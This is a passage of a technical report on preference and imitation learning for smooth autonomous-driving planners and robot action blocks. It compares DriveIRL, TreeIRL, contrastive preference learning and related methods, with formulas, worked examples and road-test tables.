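If three candidate plans score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probability of the plan the driver chose, so nobody has to rank the plans. This is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning over a short list of plans.

In simulation, DriveIRL had a comfort score of 0.840 out of 1. Without the peak jerk input the score fell only to 0.825, but without the input that links the plan to past motion it fell to 0.697. How well a plan continued the car's recent motion apparently mattered more than its own peak jerk. (The simulator moved the car directly along each plan, which exaggerated some jerks.)

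Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver stepped in twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to establish much about safety.

### TreeIRL: a search for better candidates

A scorer can only choose from the candidate plans it gets. Phan-Minh and colleagues checked this by always selecting the candidate closest to the human's drive. These selections scored 0.880 for comfort, compared with 0.962 for the human drives and 0.851 for DriveIRL's own choices, so most of DriveIRL's shortfall relative to the human drives came from the candidates.

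Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, replaced the fixed menu with Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in the Go program AlphaGo. TreeIRL handles speed along a lane, not steering:

1. The search builds plans from jerks of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s³, each held for half a second. Over eight seconds that allows $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, plans.
2. It runs 400 simulated look-aheads and concentrates on branches with low hand-written costs for jerk, acceleration, wrong speed, collisions and small gaps.
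3. It keeps 100 of the most visited branches and completes each with a simple car-following rule.
4. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like plan.
5. A smoother makes small corrections, and the car follows the start of the result.

The search mostly handles safety and progress, while the learned scorer chooses between gentle and abrupt ways of doing the same thing. In 7,051 simulated scenarios, the search alone and the full system both scored 0.98 on nuPlan's lenient comfort limits. Road tests in Las Vegas showed a clearer difference. The table gives the average number of miles between events, so higher is better.

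| Event | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Jerky driving, flagged by staff | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| Harsh braking, flagged by staff | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Mild uncomfortable braking, from logs | 7.2 | 64.3 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Brake taps, from logs | 1.08 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The road results favour TreeIRL on every metric except logged mild braking, although Tomov and colleagues say they favour it on all of them. Adding the learned scorer to the search made staff report jerky driving almost five times less often, but the number of logged brake taps (braking jerk above 4.25 m/s³) hardly changed. This may be because staff responded more to the pattern of braking than to its peaks, as Horn and colleagues' passengers seemed to. TreeIRL covered 268 miles and the other systems between 64 and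 116, so comparisons of the rarer events are uncertain.

### Preferences without a reward model

DriveIRL and TreeIRL learn a score and then search for a plan that does well on it. *Contrastive preference learning* removes the separate score and trains a policy directly on comparisons. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which a judge prefers the segment closer to optimal behaviour. Write $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ for the advantage of an action. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, so with a discount the model becomes

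$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^-, a_t^-)\Big)$$

where the plus sign marks the preferred segment. They then assume a maximum entropy policy, for which an earlier section derived an exponential formula. With $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$, and soft versions of the values, it reads

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

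Substituting this into the preference model removes the advantage and leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

Ordinary supervised learning can minimise this, with no reward model and no trial and error.

In an example with two segments of two steps each and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.20 and 0.06, so the predicted preference is $0.20/(0.20+0.06) = 0.77$ and the loss is 0.26.

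The loss still adds up one term per step. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.25 for the preferred actions would also multiply to 0.20, so this comparison can't be used to determine which of the two actions was good. To detect chatter, the policy needs the previous command as an input, as a reward model does.

One ambiguity disappears because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the overall level of the scores. Hejna and colleagues point out that many policies can still share the lowest loss when data are limited. They break these ties by giving the worse segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to recorded actions.

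The direct method beat one that learns a reward first on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, where software generated the preferences and both methods received measurements instead of images. With camera images and few comparisons, the two did about equally well, but the direct method trained 1.6 times as fast. With 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset, it scored higher than the reward-learning method on three of four datasets from walking and hopping robots. On the fourth, it scored 48 and the reward-learning method scored 72. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same loss.

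*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses distances instead of probabilities. The method measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one at each step, averages this over the segment, and trains the policy to be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones. If the average distances are 0.2 for the preferred segment and 0.6 for the rejected one, the predicted preference for the first is $1/(1+e^{-0.4}) = 0.60$. Adding 1 to both distances would leave that unchanged, so the policy could drift away from both segments. To prevent this, the method gives the rejected segment less weight.

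With human preferences, this method averaged 78.8 on six walking and running datasets, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer. On two tasks with a robot hand and a pen it averaged 75.7, which even beat 52.6 for a standard method with the true reward. But an average distance can't detect chatter. If the preferred drive holds its steering command at 0, a policy that always outputs 0.1 and a policy that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 are equally far from it. (The paper's "smoothness" term concerns the predicted preferences, which should barely change between two overlapping segments. It doesn't concern motion.)

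### Good plans, bad plans and takeovers

No sum over steps is needed if the policy's action is a complete plan. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each of 256 four-second plans a single probability. Their planner, EMPlan, starts from typical human trajectories, shifts each to suit the road, and follows the one with the highest score.

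After EMPlan's initial training, software sorts the more human-like plans into good, bad and in-between, so the method doesn't need pairs. Further training then makes the good plans more probable and the bad ones less so. This raised the score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 88.3 to 89.6. A formula, rather than a person, supplies the preferences. It combines similarity to the human drive, collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort.

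The last three enter the formula as

$$\log \frac{5 \times \text{progress} + 5 \times \text{time to collision} + 2 \times \text{comfort}}{12}$$

A plan that fails the comfort test but is otherwise perfect scores $\ln(10/12) = -0.18$. The threshold for a good plan is −0.6, so an uncomfortable plan can easily count as good. Nearly every plan passes the benchmark's comfort test, so we can learn very little about comfort from the result.

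Human takeovers are a more direct sign that a plan was bad. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 of them from cars in three Chinese cities. Drivers often react late and sometimes take over for no good reason, so instead of copying what the driver did next, the researchers build a list of alternatives for the seconds before each takeover. Some are the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others are variations on the car's own plans. A network scores each six-second alternative as a whole. It is trained both to match expert driving and to lower the scores of recorded trajectories that led to a takeover.

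The scorer then chooses new training targets for the driving model, but only within six seconds of a takeover and when an alternative trajectory scores clearly higher than the recorded one. It runs only during training, so it adds no delay on the road. In simulated scenes rebuilt from other takeovers, this method raised the success rate from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for copying the recorded drives. Training the planner directly to maximise the frozen scorer's output reached only 77.3%, possibly because the new plans became too different from those used to train the scorer.

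Success here meant valid output and no collisions, so a jerky drive could succeed. The targets may also add some roughness. When a correction is moved to an earlier time, its starting speed can differ from the car's by up to 5 m/s, and closing that gap in the first 0.1 seconds would take an acceleration of 50 m/s². A controller would have to smooth that out.

### Beating an acceptable drive

A demonstration can also set a minimum standard. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) draws on Herbert Simon's 1956 idea of *satisficing*, which is that people facing a hard task look for something good enough rather than the best. A novice might accept a slow, jerky lunar landing as long as it doesn't crash. The learner should therefore do at least as well as the demonstrator on everything the demonstrator might care about.

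The training penalty compares a learner's trajectory $\tau$ with a demonstration $\tilde\tau$ on several costs $f_k$:

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\tau) - f_k(\tilde\tau)) + 1\big)$$

The penalty reaches zero when the learner is better on every cost by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Suppose the costs are duration and total jerk, and both $\alpha_k$ are 1. A demonstrator takes 8 seconds with a total jerk of 5. A learner that takes 6 seconds with a jerk of 7 has a penalty of $0 + 3 = 3$, because the time it saves can't offset its extra jerk. A reward that added the two costs would rate the drives equally. If the learner lowers its jerk to 4, the penalty is zero.

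The comparison can cover a whole trajectory or part of one. With partial comparisons, training searches for the parts that are hardest for the learner to beat, so the learner can still learn from a well-executed merge in an otherwise poor drive. T-REX would label that merge as bad along with the rest of the drive.

The table gives average true scores. The demonstrations for the first four tasks came from a partly trained policy.

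| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with the same cost features | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Two-legged walker | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

These results are for the version that compares whole trajectories and keeps practising in the simulator. It was the only version to beat the human players' average, and it did so narrowly. The two versions that compared parts of trajectories scored 6 and −76, so focusing on good parts didn't help with real people's trajectories.

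*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* describes a failure in a pole-balancing task that resembles jerky driving. T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than any demonstration had, because its single learned reward allowed it to trade extra movement for better balance. The paper's own method limits only the costs on its list, which in the robot experiments included control effort but not changes in command. When the researchers learned the costs from preferences instead of listing them, the lunar lander's score fell to −269, although the walker's rose to 2,592.

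### Where one plan meets the next

Even a small mismatch between two smooth plans can cause a large jerk. Suppose the current plan has an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² when the new plan takes over at 0.5 m/s². If the change happens over 0.1 seconds, the jerk is 5 m/s³, which is above nuPlan's limit of 4.13 m/s³, even if neither plan contains a jerk above 1 m/s³.

The replanning rate limits how often the planner can switch between manoeuvres. Ren and colleagues' planner produces a six-second plan of 60 points ten times a second, so the car executes only about the first point of each. The passenger then mostly feels the step from one plan to the next, and the smoothness of the rest of each plan hardly matters. If merging ahead of a van and merging behind it have almost equal scores, small changes in the sensor readings can change the choice several times a second. Replanning every two seconds would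 allow only one switch in that time, but at 30 m/s the car would travel 60 metres before it could respond to anything new.

Rowe and colleagues list results for ten planners on NAVSIM's newer version. In the first stage of the test, scores for comfort within a drive range only from 95.6 to 97.8 out of 100, while scores for agreement between successive plans range from 28.4 to 80.4. The planner that scored 28.4 for agreement has the second-highest overall score. The comparison also includes two pairs of planners in which one version outputs a single plan and the other picks the best of 64. Each pair was tested in both stages, and the version that picks had lower agreement in three of the four comparisons. This is weak evidence that choosing afresh from many candidates makes jumps between successive plans more likely.

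Starting each new plan where the previous one left off can cause jerky driving as well as prevent it. TreeIRL's search assumes that the car has already carried out its last jerk command. Tomov and colleagues first combined the search with a slow program for turning plans into commands. They suspect that, while this program was still working on gentle braking, the search added several more rounds of braking, so the next plan to get through suddenly called for a hard stop. The car tapped its brakes every 0.6 miles with the slow program, compared with every 1.5 miles with a faster one. DriveIRL, which plans from the car's measured position, did better with the slow program.

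Changing reward weights can also cause a jump. After building a planner with fixed weights, Rosbach and colleagues built one in which a neural network predicts new weights for each situation. If the predicted weight on jerk dropped between two planning cycles, the planner could switch to a rougher plan even though nothing on the road had changed. Their network therefore applies attention, a learned way of deciding how much each earlier input matters, to the weights from past cycles. This keeps the driving style consistent until the situation changes.

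### Blocks of robot actions

Many recent robot policies, including many vision-language-action models, output a block of actions at once, such as 50 joint positions for one second of movement. Motion within a block can be very smooth because the network produces all the positions together. At the boundary between blocks, the robot has the same problem as a car. If one block ends with a joint at 30.0 degrees and the next starts at 30.6, the joint suddenly has to move 0.6 degrees in 0.02 seconds, a speed of 30 degrees per second.

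Engineers can join blocks by fading from the old one to the new one. Over ten steps, this spreads out the 0.6 degrees and adds only 3 degrees per second. They can also request a new block at every step and average all the predictions for the current moment, which smooths out small disagreements. Averaging fails when the blocks follow different plans. If one block passes to the left of a cup and the next passes to the right, their average goes through the cup.

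Another way is to make the new block fit the old one. If the network takes 0.1 seconds to compute a block, the robot executes five more actions from the old block in the meantime. The policy can treat those five as fixed and generate the rest as a continuation. This is closer to what DriveIRL's past-motion input did for comfort, and it avoids averaging two incompatible movements. It works less well when the scene changes suddenly, because the new block has to begin with actions chosen before the change.

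### Credit, candidates and reaction time

Whole-trajectory methods make it harder to learn which part of a plan was good. A low score for a six-second plan could come from its first half-second or its last. Tomov and colleagues compare candidates with the human drive mainly on the early part of each trajectory, since the car will replan before it reaches the rest. Shah and colleagues calculate their penalty for the whole trajectory, then divide it among its states according to how much each added to the costs. This gives the reinforcement learning algorithm a signal for every step, although the comparison with the demonstrator still determines which costs count.

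Trying out new plans is also harder than trying out new commands. In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that adding independent noise to each point makes a plan less smooth. With points 0.1 seconds apart, 1 centimetre of noise produces a typical jerk of about 45 m/s³. The researchers instead shift all the points in one random direction, by an amount that grows steadily from the first point to the last. This adds a constant velocity and no jerk, apart from a small jump at the start.

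Zeng and colleagues also warn that picking from a finite set of plans can miss the best one and takes time to compute. DriveIRL's safety filter illustrates the first problem. In 134 simulated scenarios where another car cut in abruptly, the filter roughly halved collisions but lowered the comfort score from 0.86 to 0.75, because the plans it let through often braked too hard. TreeIRL had about as few collisions but scored 0.87 for comfort. Adding candidates may help little. When Chen and colleagues went from 128 to 512 starting plans, their score rose by only 0.2 points, whereas letting the network adjust each plan had raised it by 6.2. Neither DriveIRL nor TreeIRL can make the lane change described at the start of this report, since both were built to follow a lane.

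Computing time limits how quickly the car can react. The chosen version of TreeIRL's search takes about 10 milliseconds, while a version that used a learned policy throughout took 912, far too long for a car that has to replan ten times a second. A robot that executes a full one-second block of actions before looking again has a similar delay, even if its network computes instantly. If the cup slides away just after the block begins, the gripper still closes smoothly on the place where the cup was.
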